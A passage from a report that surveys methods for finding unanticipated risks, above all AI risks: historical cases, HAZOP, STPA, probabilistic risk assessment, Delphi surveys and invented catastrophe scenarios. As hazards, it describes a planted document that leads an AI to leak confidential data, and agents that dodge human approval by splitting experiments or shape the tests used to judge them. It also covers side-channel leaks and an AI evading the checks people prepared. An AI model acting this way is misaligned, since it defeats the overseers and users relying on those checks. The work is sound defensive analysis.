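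Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling from nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross thinks institutional interests help explain this split, because nuclear weapons are less useful to a country that would starve after its own successful attack. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

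Teller also took part in this dispute. He argued that the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know whether a nuclear war would cool the planet, though he did not directly deny that it would. Forty years earlier, in 1946, he and his colleagues had instead assumed the worst where they lacked data.

The weapons establishment has been slow to study the question. Ross reports that the US Defense Department's assessments have covered only immediate military effects, such as blast and local fallout.

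### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and every molecule would have to switch at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

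Scientists have worked on mirror molecules for decades because the body breaks them down slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Some had the long-term goal of creating a whole mirror organism. A few had written about the dangers, but *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a paper in Science with 38 authors, was the first thorough analysis. Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

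Researchers realised that the property that makes mirror-image molecules useful could also make a mirror bacterium, built entirely from such molecules, deadly. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside animals. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Antibiotics might protect some people, but they could not be used to treat a whole ecosystem.

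All of this is inference, since no such organism exists. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports a counterargument from British science advisers that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The Science paper put the technology at least a decade away, and two of its authors later wrote in Think Global Health that it could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

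The paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, that funders refuse to pay for attempts, and that governments consider controls on key ingredients such as a complete mirror genome. It asked for no new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules. The response has been quick compared with the other cases. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reports that a US policy released in July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms as prohibited research in a footnote. That month, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from making mirror life. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the problem.

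The US rule covers federally funded research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that controls on privately funded research would need a new law from Congress, and that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is wise at this stage.

### Three kinds of omission

In three of the cases experts left something out, and what they left out differed in kind:

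| Kind of omission | Case | How people found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error inside the calculation | Castle Bravo | A full-scale test | Moments to see the error; the cause is still uncertain |
| An effect outside the discipline | Nuclear winter | Work by scientists in other fields | 37 years after Hiroshima |
| A goal nobody had examined thoroughly for danger | Mirror bacteria | A joint study that included people who had held the goal | Decades after work on mirror molecules began |

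A test can correct a calculation only if people survive it. Castle Bravo showed that its yield had been miscalculated, though its fallout harmed islanders. If a test had ignited the atmosphere, no one would have been left to correct the error. For a danger of that size, the evidence has to come from smaller experiments, such as those at Oak Ridge, or from assumptions that deliberately overstate the risk.

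Weapons designers could have calculated blast more accurately without discovering nuclear winter, because blast calculations don't cover effects such as failed rice harvests. For the same reason, weapons specialists should show the baseline list of AI scenarios to people who study other subjects, such as economics or how institutions fail.

Mirror bacteria are the most encouraging case, because the warning came before anyone could build the organism. A group with knowledge of immunology, ecology and synthetic biology assumed that the project would succeed and worked out what would happen next. An analyst could do the same for each of AI developers' long-term goals, such as building AI that does most AI research. It helps if some of the people doing this want the project to succeed, since they know the technology best and nobody can dismiss them as hostile. But they also have the most to lose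 if the answer is bad, and four cases are too few to show how often such people change their minds.

### What four cases cannot show

This sample includes only hazards that somebody noticed, so it cannot show what share of dangers experts miss. It also makes discovery look faster than it is, because a recent hazard that will take a century to recognise is not yet in it. An analyst choosing cases in 1980 would have left out nuclear winter, and one choosing in 2023 would probably have left out mirror bacteria.

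Survival also distorts the record. Commenting on ignition, a reader of the Nuclear Secrecy Blog pointed out that the Earth's continued existence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a disaster. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each ran a test with a 1 in 2 chance of destroying their planet. About 500 would survive, and historians in all of them would report that the test had gone well. Oak Ridge's measurements are better evidence, because luck in the first tests could not have affected their results.

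The sample also includes only one false alarm, which is famous because it concerned the end of the world. Scientists have presumably dismissed many lesser worries without writing a report, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how likely a new warning is to be right.

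## Finding hazards by examining the system part by part

Nuclear winter went unnoticed for decades in part because blast calculations leave out smoke. Safety engineers try to prevent such gaps by dividing a system into parts and asking the same questions about each one. Many of their methods come from work on chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for methods that would suit companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They found more than 100 methods and recommended ten.

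They excluded methods for making people's routine work more reliable, because in 2023 no routine task at those companies seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They advised reconsidering the exclusion if employees began overseeing dangerous AI systems. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading companies, so checking their work has become routine and the exclusion looks out of date.

Six methods come up most often in discussions of AI:

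| Method | What it needs | What it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID (hazard identification) | An outline of the system and a varied group of people | Hazards that someone in the group has met or heard of |
| SWIFT (structured what-if technique) | A description of how people use the system | Mistakes in use, timing and handover |
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | A detailed design with a stated purpose for each part | Departures from that purpose |
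| FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) | A list of components | Single failures whose effects spread |
| Fishbone analysis | A harmful outcome that somebody has already named | Causes from several departments or fields |
| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | A map of who controls what, and what information comes back | Orders that are missing, wrong or badly timed |

### Brainstorms and guide words

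A HAZID is a structured brainstorm held early in a project, while the design can still change. Participants list each potential source of harm, what might trigger it, how bad the result could be and which safeguards would help. For an infusion pump, the list might include a flat battery and a mix-up between two drugs.

SWIFT adds prompts such as "timing" and "amount", which the leader turns into questions like "What if the nurse changes the bag an hour late?" and "What if two pumps feed the same vein?" These questions are quick to ask and need no engineering drawings, but the answers depend on who takes part.

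HAZOP is slower and more thorough. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), it dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. The team divides the system into parts that each perform a function and lists the attributes of each part, such as the pump's flow rate. It then combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". "No flow" might mean a blocked tube, and "other than the right drug" might mean a mislabelled bag. For each combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent it.

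The number of combinations to check grows quickly. A system with 20 parts, 4 attributes per part and 8 guide words has 20 × 4 × 8 = 640, many of them meaningless.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts HAZOP to systems that learn from data, explains that the method assumes problems arise only where a system departs from its designers' intentions. In Bostrom's example, the mathematics machine destroys humanity while working on the problem its makers set. A HAZOP team could miss that danger unless it also questioned the designers' intentions.

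### Components and causes

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as a bottom-up method. Engineers take each component, list the ways it can fail and predict how each failure would affect the rest of the system. In a drug pump, for example, a worn motor slows the flow, so the patient gets too little of the drug.

Examining a system part by part works well when engineers know the components. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) makes the comparison with a power grid. An engineer can diagram the grid's generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the figures. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts that way. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is still useful for the ordinary software and hardware around the model.

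Fishbone analysis works backwards from a harmful outcome to its possible causes. The team writes the outcome at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and draws groups of possible causes as the bones. Koessler and Schuett recommend it for AI because a team can start from a feared result without knowing how it would come about. But the lines all run towards the head, so the diagram has no good way to show causes that feed back into each other. For example, if one company cuts its safety testing because a rival did, and the rival then cuts more, each company's decision is both a cause and an effect.

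### Orders that go wrong

STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" in a narrower sense than usual, for a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
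2. The analyst draws a map of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each order, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. The analyst works out why each unsafe order might occur.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to AI coding agents inside an AI company. It uses public documents to model a generic company in which a safety team, software engineers and an agent all influence the code. One unsafe order it identifies is a shutdown command that the safety team sends after the agent has produced something harmful. The command might be late because the team knows what to do but needs too many signatures, or because the warning sits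 in a queue.

No component breaks in either case. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a system can end in a loss even when every part of a control loop works properly. The main advantage of STPA over FMEA is that it can find such losses.

Critics object that STPA takes too much time. Mylius answers with a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial shows that STPA can take a reasonable amount of time, but it is weak evidence that the method would find an existential risk, because it concerned the reliability of a service, where engineers can compare their findings with past failures.

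### From the system to society

A company's engineers have good reasons to limit their analysis to the company, but anyone looking for existential risks has to look beyond it. Wisakanto and colleagues developed a method for doing this by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely different chains of events are to damage a reactor's core.

The assessor begins by listing aspects of the AI system under four headings. Capabilities are what it can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as biochemistry. Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are the parts of the world it could harm, from a person's body to an ecosystem. The full list has five levels, running from these headings through groups of aspects and clusters of hazards to individual hazards.

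Assessors use three exercises to find possible dangers from the list of aspects. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, keeps the others fixed and asks what new harm becomes possible. Another exercise distinguishes between harm from incompetence, when the system fails at something people want, and harm from competence, when it succeeds at something they don't want. Harm from competence includes the case HAZOP misses, Bostrom's extremely competent machine.

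In the third exercise, analysts look for aspects that are dangerous together. Skill at reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might each be tolerable alone. The number of combinations grows fast with the number of aspects. Forty aspects form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest examining pairs systematically and relying on known or imagined threats for larger groups.

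The assessor then traces a path from the system to the harm. In one example, an AI system can collect outside documents for its own use. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Weeks later, the system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to a stranger. A path has six elements: a source in the system, a first hazard, one or more steps in between, a mechanism that spreads or changes the danger, a final hazard and the part of society that is harmed. Assessors can work forward from the source or backward from the harm, and if they find a path in only one direction, they know where to look again.

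Finally, assessors assign each path a likelihood and a severity, using broad bands because there are no statistics on AI catastrophes. The bands are still judgements, but assessors have to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each one.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible for a first search, provided somebody later studies the worst paths to harm in more detail.

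### An example: AI agents that run a company's research

In an imaginary company, 50 AI agents design experiments, write the code, run it and use the results to plan more experiments. The company's main safeguard is that a scientist must review each proposal and approve or reject it before the agents act.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP in their study, partly because it relies on each part of a system having a clear purpose. This is a fair objection to using HAZOP on a neural network, but human approval does have a clear purpose, so guide words work well on it. The guide word "too late" concerns timing and overlaps with the third stage of STPA.

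| Guide word | What goes wrong with approval | Is it on the baseline list? |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agents run an experiment that nobody approved | Yes, under loss of control |
| More | Scientists receive more proposals than they can examine | Partly: the list has people handing over control, without this cause |
| Other than | Scientists approve the agents' explanation, or judge the work by tests the agents wrote | No |
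| Too late | A refusal arrives after the agents have acted | Partly: the list has AI outrunning its overseers, but not a sound decision that arrives late |

The guide word **no** covers ways an experiment could go ahead without approval. A software fault might skip the approval step. An agent might also split one large experiment into pieces too small to need permission, or deliberately get around the rule. These are causes of dangers that are already known. If people then cannot stop the agents, the result is the loss of control that *Converging Risks* and *Superintelligence Strategy* describe. If the experiment helps someone make a pathogen, it also belongs under weapon development.

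**More.** Suppose the company has ten scientists, each working eight hours a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. They can review 240 proposals a day. If the agents submit 2,400, the scientists have two minutes for each. They could leave most of the proposals waiting, but a company that pays for 50 agents will want to keep them busy. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same pressure on people who review code. They point out that other safeguards tend to weaken at the same time through changes that are each reasonable on their own, as when managers grant exceptions or engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything.

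The exercise adds something measurable to the baseline list. A company can count proposals per reviewer and notice a problem long before anyone would say that people had lost control.

**Other than.** The scientist might approve something other than the experiment. When an agent submits code with an explanation, the reviewer reads the explanation first and then checks that the code matches it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would have this problem, because the agent has already framed the question.

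A slower version of this problem changes the standard that reviewers judge by. Besides experiments, the agents write tests and documents that reviewers use to decide what looks normal. If the agents share a bias, it will gradually enter the tests that should detect it, even though the scientists still have to approve each proposal and the agents obey every refusal.

The baseline list has nothing quite like this. Nobody wants the harm, it involves no weapon or scarce material, and it doesn't happen on a particular date. The company is easy to identify, but it may not have broken any rule. The mechanism isn't on the nonproliferation list, but it isn't new to safety engineers, since Carlucci and colleagues published it in June 2026.

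It is also far from an existential risk, as the six-part path shows. The source is the agents' ability to design and judge research. The first hazard is tests that share the agents' errors. Other companies then buy the same agents and copy the tests, so they all make the same mistakes. The final hazard would be a false finding about safety that no independent group could detect, which would harm the institutions society relies on to correct mistakes. The path has no step that makes the harm permanent. Products might fail visibly, or a university might repeat the work without the agents. This remains a candidate risk until someone can explain why those corrections would not happen.

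The scientist may refuse an experiment **too late**. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay, which appears in the public documents they studied, is short enough given how fast agents work. If each of the 50 agents acts once every ten seconds, they take 50 × 180 = 9,000 actions in that time. Later experiments may already depend on the refused one.

The baseline list omits that the scientist's decision is correct but still useless. Making the agents wait for permission would solve that problem but slow down the research. The company also has to decide who can stop everything. Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority in the public documents for expanding a model's use, but none for reducing it.

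### Where the methods fail

The example was manageable because it had one company and one rule. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that HAZOP results become questionable when the boundary of the study is too large or unclear. For a general-purpose model, the boundary is both, because the model has no single intended use. In a hospital, for example, "human approval" would mean something different, and the team would have to start the analysis again.

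Analyzing institutions separately can also miss feedback between them. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the developer and defined losses from the developer's side. They acknowledged that this seems to understate the stakes, but thought that including society's losses would make the analysis too vague to act on. Within that boundary, pressure from competitors is an external condition. Yet if two companies each shorten their reviews to keep up with the other, they partly create the pressure they are responding to, and separate analyses of the two companies would both miss this loop.

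Chin recommends STPA for such risks, and Mylius suggests including regulators and suppliers of computing power in the map. That would help with organisations that can give each other orders, but rival companies can't, so the most important connection between them would not appear as an order.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different maps and find different hazards. They used a language model to suggest ways that orders might go wrong, and caution that this can skew which failures people consider. Comparing lists from independent teams is one way to estimate what they have all missed.

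Many analysts check their work against a taxonomy, a list of risks sorted into categories. The largest effort to combine these lists is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) reports that the database held 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The database sorts risks into seven subject areas, and by whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. Sorting makes it easier to see which topics few sources cover, such as the welfare of AI systems.

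But a database made from 43 lists cannot contain a risk that all 43 left out. Adding more lists helps only if their authors looked for risks in different places, but many authors start by reading earlier taxonomies.

Risk categories also reflect decisions about scope. The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. The report explains this choice, but someone who copies only the three headings may take the list for a complete one.

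### Whether a partial search is worth doing

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves much of this unresolved. Among the questions that Ziosi and colleagues raise about identifying risks are these:

- **How can developers take account of tools, settings and users as well as a model's abilities?** Companies' safety frameworks concentrate on abilities. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure to apply what risk managers already know.
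- **How can a search capture feedback, complex interactions and unknown risks?** Here they think AI challenges the established methods themselves.
- **How can analysts find events that have never happened?** Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention.
- **How well do the safeguards work?** Many are too new to have a record, and specialists have not reached a consensus on how to judge them.

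They also ask how anyone can foresee harms that appear only after other companies have built a model into their products. They deliberately propose no solutions.

These methods may give AI companies a false sense of security. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss one form of this danger, which safety engineers call "paper safety", in which people fill in the documents to justify a decision they have already made. They also ask who should decide which hazards count. This matters because a company that chooses its own list can leave out the awkward ones.

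The usual reply is that safety engineers have never expected a complete list. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that formal safety engineering assumes people will make mistakes. Practitioners therefore combine several methods, including consulting experienced specialists and using checklists, to reduce the chance of overlooking something. The paper offers its own catalogue as a checklist and warns readers not to treat it as exhaustive.

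Without a method like HAZOP, the search for hazards often goes unrecorded. Mylius found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. A workshop may well find a danger that HAZOP would miss, but if nobody writes down what the participants considered, an outsider cannot tell whether they rejected a risk for good reasons or never thought of it.

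A record is most useful when it includes the ideas that analysts rejected. Carlucci and colleagues report two. One, in which an agent leaked information through the side effects of its work, seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. If a company later removes one of those safeguards, its analysts will know to reconsider the leak.

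## Finding hazards by building scenarios and asking experts

Analysts who use part-by-part methods such as HAZOP and STPA start from a system and look for ways it could go wrong. Scenario builders instead start from the world around the system, choosing a feared outcome or a combination of uncertain conditions and working out how it might come about. They can therefore study pressures that an analyst of a single company treats as external, such as competition. But they have no diagram for tracking which parts they have checked, so their results depend more on who takes part.

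### Combining uncertain conditions

Scenario planners first choose the uncertainties that matter most to a decision. For AI, these might be how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. The planners then pick a few values for each and combine them. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI strategy, gives an example with three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty, which makes nine scenarios. Planners combine the uncertainties because which value of one is preferable can depend on the value of another. For example, a late arrival seems preferable if AGI is hard to make safe, but perhaps not if it is easy.

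The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield in which five uncertainties produced 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield examined the uncertainties mostly one at a time, so they gave up most of what they could have learned from the combinations. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 uncertainties and got 15,116,544 combinations. Reading them at one a minute would take almost 29 years without a break. The researchers instead asked experts for forecasts on each uncertainty and used a computer to find four scenarios that fitted the main clusters of answers.

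Clustering is a reasonable way to prepare for the futures that experts expect, but it is poorly suited to finding unanticipated risks because it discards the combinations that few experts expect. An analyst searching for new hazards could keep the four scenarios and add twenty drawn at random from the discarded combinations. Many of these would turn out to be impossible, but the analyst would have to write down why.

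### Working backwards from a catastrophe

Fishbone analysis also works backwards, usually from a failure inside an organisation. To search for existential risks, an analyst can start from a state of the world from which humanity could not recover. This excludes many harmful events. Convergence Analysis points out that common lists of AI threats include events, such as a massive cyberattack or a sudden market crash, that would not directly threaten humanity's future. These events could still matter indirectly by weakening society's response to other dangers or serving as a warning.

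The analyst then works backward from the final state to the present, asking what must have been true just before each step, who would normally have prevented that step, and why they failed.

An analyst could try this on the candidate risk from the previous section, in which AI agents at an imaginary research company share errors that lead to a false finding about safety. Working backwards, the analyst would need to explain why nobody ever corrected the finding, which the earlier story did not do. In this scenario, universities must have stopped repeating such work or started using the same agents to do it. Products based on the finding must have worked well until it was too late to withdraw them. Earlier, funders must have decided that independent checks were a waste of money, and an analyst can look for signs of that today. If these conditions could not plausibly all hold, the candidate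 risk is probably not existential.

A chain built this way looks more inevitable than it is, because the analyst has followed only the branches that end in disaster. Writing down what else could have happened at each step helps correct that.

### Scanning for early signs

Horizon scanners look for early signs of change in research papers, product launches and interviews, and consider what each sign could lead to. They have to decide which subject to watch, how far ahead to look, whom to ask and how often to repeat the scan.

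The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, produces *AIxBio Horizon Scans* every six months. They review what AI can do in the life sciences and what it may do over the next three years. Each scan draws on published work and about 10 to 20 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. A working group then comments on the draft and points out gaps. NTI invites both new and earlier experts each time, so some participants can compare the field with how it was six months before, while others bring fresh assumptions.

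For the first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran drew on interviews and discussions with 21 experts in late 2025 and made predictions for the next 6 to 18 months and the next 2 to 5 years. One prediction for the earlier period was progress towards laboratories that need no human staff. Teran points out that existing oversight relies on trained scientists noticing dangerous work, so removing the scientists would also remove that safeguard. A list of what AI models can do might easily omit this hazard, because it comes from the absence of people.

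Teran also recorded where the experts disagreed. Some thought biology already had enough data and needed only an AI capable enough to connect it, while others thought the data was too messy and incomplete. Averaging their opinions would have hidden the assumption about the data that later scans most need to check.

In the spring 2026 scan, Teran (2026) found that advances that looked small individually were significant in combination. For instance, AI coding tools had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. Regular scans help analysts notice this kind of change, since each advance alone might seem too small to justify a report.

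The first scan came out in March 2026, months after the interviews, so the dates of its earliest predictions had almost arrived. The scans' subject also limits what they can find. Most of the dangers they describe fall under weapon development on the baseline list, and experts on AI and biology have little reason to mention a fault in the software that runs power grids.

NTI interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and reported the range of their answers without seeking a consensus. One danger the study identifies is the use of AI and large collections of data to target the people responsible for nuclear security. This danger is more specific than anything on the baseline list, and it might have been left out if the team had sought agreement.

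### Asking experts in rounds

In a Delphi study, organisers question experts separately, show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and then ask again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Repeated rounds help separate real disagreements from misunderstandings of the questions. The organisers have to decide who counts as an expert, what to ask, how many rounds to run and how much agreement to call a consensus.

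*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare 24 risks. The project came from the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. It recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

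For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each was in the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

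| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new precautions were taken. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

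These figures estimate the risk of catastrophe, which is a broader category than existential risk. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. The figures can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. They also described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

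The ranking is imprecise. The three risks with the highest average severity all scored 3.49 out of 5, and the 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. People who answer surveys about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and these experts were rating their own specialities. Whether trained forecasters would do better is disputed.

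### Why a list of 24 cannot reveal a 25th

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines published taxonomies. Experts could change their ratings between rounds, but the list of risks stayed the same. An expert who thought of a 25th risk could only rate it under the nearest heading or describe it in a comment. One expert commented that the study's list of seven groups affected by AI needed another category, for people who receive an AI-enabled product or service, but the published results still use the original seven.

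A listed risk can also be almost impossible to rate. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten types of harm on the scale covered harm to an AI. Experts struggled to rate it, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their charts, warning that its low ratings do not mean it is unimportant.

The list keeps changing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described an early version with 23 subdomains, one fewer than in the survey. In December 2025, a month after the final round, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 more risk categories from nine more frameworks. Most, but not all, of the risks in the database fit under the 24 headings. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the database's creators warned that it might omit new risks, risks specific to one field, and risks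 they had missed through their own bias.

A fixed list made sense for this study, whose purpose was to rank known risks. To search for new ones, organisers could ask experts in the first round which catastrophes were missing, then have them rate the answers in the second. This would bring in duplicates and some strange suggestions, and it would take more of the experts' time, when Saeri and colleagues were already worried about asking too much of them.

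### Putting a price on invented catastrophes

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a procedure that alternates between inventing catastrophes and estimating their likelihood and cost. The idea comes from a US government programme for terrorism insurance. The programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, scattering radioactive caesium over the city. Insurers could then work out which of the buildings and workers they covered would have been affected.

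Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second. A good scenario describes who or what acts (people, machines or nature) and in what order. It should also include a point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, because that shows where a precaution could help.

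The procedure has six steps. In the example below, the story and every number and date are invented for illustration.

1. An agency writes a detailed catastrophe. In January 2030, AI agents built on a single model manage the settings that protect power grids in 12 countries by disconnecting equipment before it overheats. The agents have misjudged the load in very cold weather, and the tests they wrote contain the same mistake. During a cold spell, 300 large transformers burn out in two days, and replacing them takes 18 months. An independent team checking the settings in the autumn would have found the error.
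2. The agency sends the story to underwriters, who specialise in estimating insured risks. They put the loss at $400 billion and the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year.
3. The underwriters also follow real events. A small grid operator reports that its agents' tests missed a similar fault, so they raise the chance to 1 in 500.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events. The story adds $400 billion ÷ 500 = $800 million a year in expected losses. Ordinary blackouts, which have a long record, account for another $2 billion, so the total is $2.8 billion.
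5. The agency publishes the story and the revised estimates.
6. The agency writes another story, perhaps about hospitals that all use the same AI model, and returns to step 2.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend continuing as long as the benefits of another round outweigh the resources it takes. These benefits include better estimates and any precautions identified through the story. The grid story might be worth writing if it led operators to pay for an independent check, even if the underwriters' estimates were poor.

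The story falls outside most of the baseline list because nobody intends the harm or uses a weapon. At $400 billion, it would count as a catastrophe in the MIT and Queensland survey, but it is far from existential because factories eventually replace the transformers.

The procedure handles that distinction poorly. Its mathematics requires a finite average loss, and nobody can sensibly name an insurance price for humanity's future. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of assigning an infinite loss to a single imagined event, because that loss would outweigh every benefit of AI. Analysts using the procedure to look for existential risks should therefore also ask at the second step whether survivors could rebuild and, if not, what would stop them.

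### Do vivid stories distort the results?

Critics can object that scenarios are only speculation, and that a vivid story seems more likely than it is. Adding detail makes an event easier to picture but makes that exact event less probable. If a story needs five things to happen, each with a 1 in 2 chance given those before it, the story has a 1 in 32 chance. The chance of a bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on one day is close to zero, so underwriters have to consider a wider class of similar attacks. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details underwriters need for that. Bajema and Zarka avoided the problem by keeping speculative scenarios out of their study of weapons.

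News coverage of the Delphi survey shows how readers can mistake a broad estimate for the probability of one specific scenario. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* opened with AI leaders' fear of a killer pathogen and then cited the survey's 12% figures. Axios called the pathogen unlikely, but a hurried reader could conclude that experts had given it a 12% chance. One of those figures covers every kind of weapon as well as cyberattacks, the other covers an even broader set of dangers, and financial losses alone could meet the threshold for either.

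The reply is that excluding unprecedented events also distorts the result, because an event left out of the total counts as having no risk at all. Carpenter and colleagues use Taleb's name for this mistake, the "Lucretius problem", in which people assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record. They express the error as a formula:

bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the estimated number of such catastrophes per year, ξ is the average loss from each, and π is the chance that an analyst would have accounted for the event without organised speculation. In the grid example, λ × ξ is $800 million a year. If π were 0.25, another invented number, the bias would be −0.75 × $800 million, an underestimate of $600 million a year.

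However, the formula compares the cautious analyst's figure with the speculators' own estimate, and the true risk may differ from both. The basic model also assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, but they will not if vivid stories push every estimate up. Suppose the true expected loss in the grid example were $50 million a year. Ignoring the story would then produce an error of $50 million, while accepting the underwriters' figure would produce one of $750 million.

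Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none, provided that it keeps generating new scenarios. Their claim seems too strong for the numbers but is more convincing for the list of hazards, because a grid engineer can check the cold-weather settings without believing the $800 million figure.

The main safeguard in *Dark Speculation* is to have underwriters estimate the probabilities of stories that other people wrote, so that they are free to call a frightening story very unlikely. The paper allows for anxious underwriters who inflate their estimates. This division of work is sensible, but the paper offers a theoretical model and does not test it on AI risks. Underwriters would also rarely learn whether their estimates were right, since most of the events would never happen.

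Publishing the scenarios is risky because a malicious reader could learn from them, and an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the behaviour that people had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though outsiders would then find it harder to judge the search for hazards.

### Recognising a poor exercise

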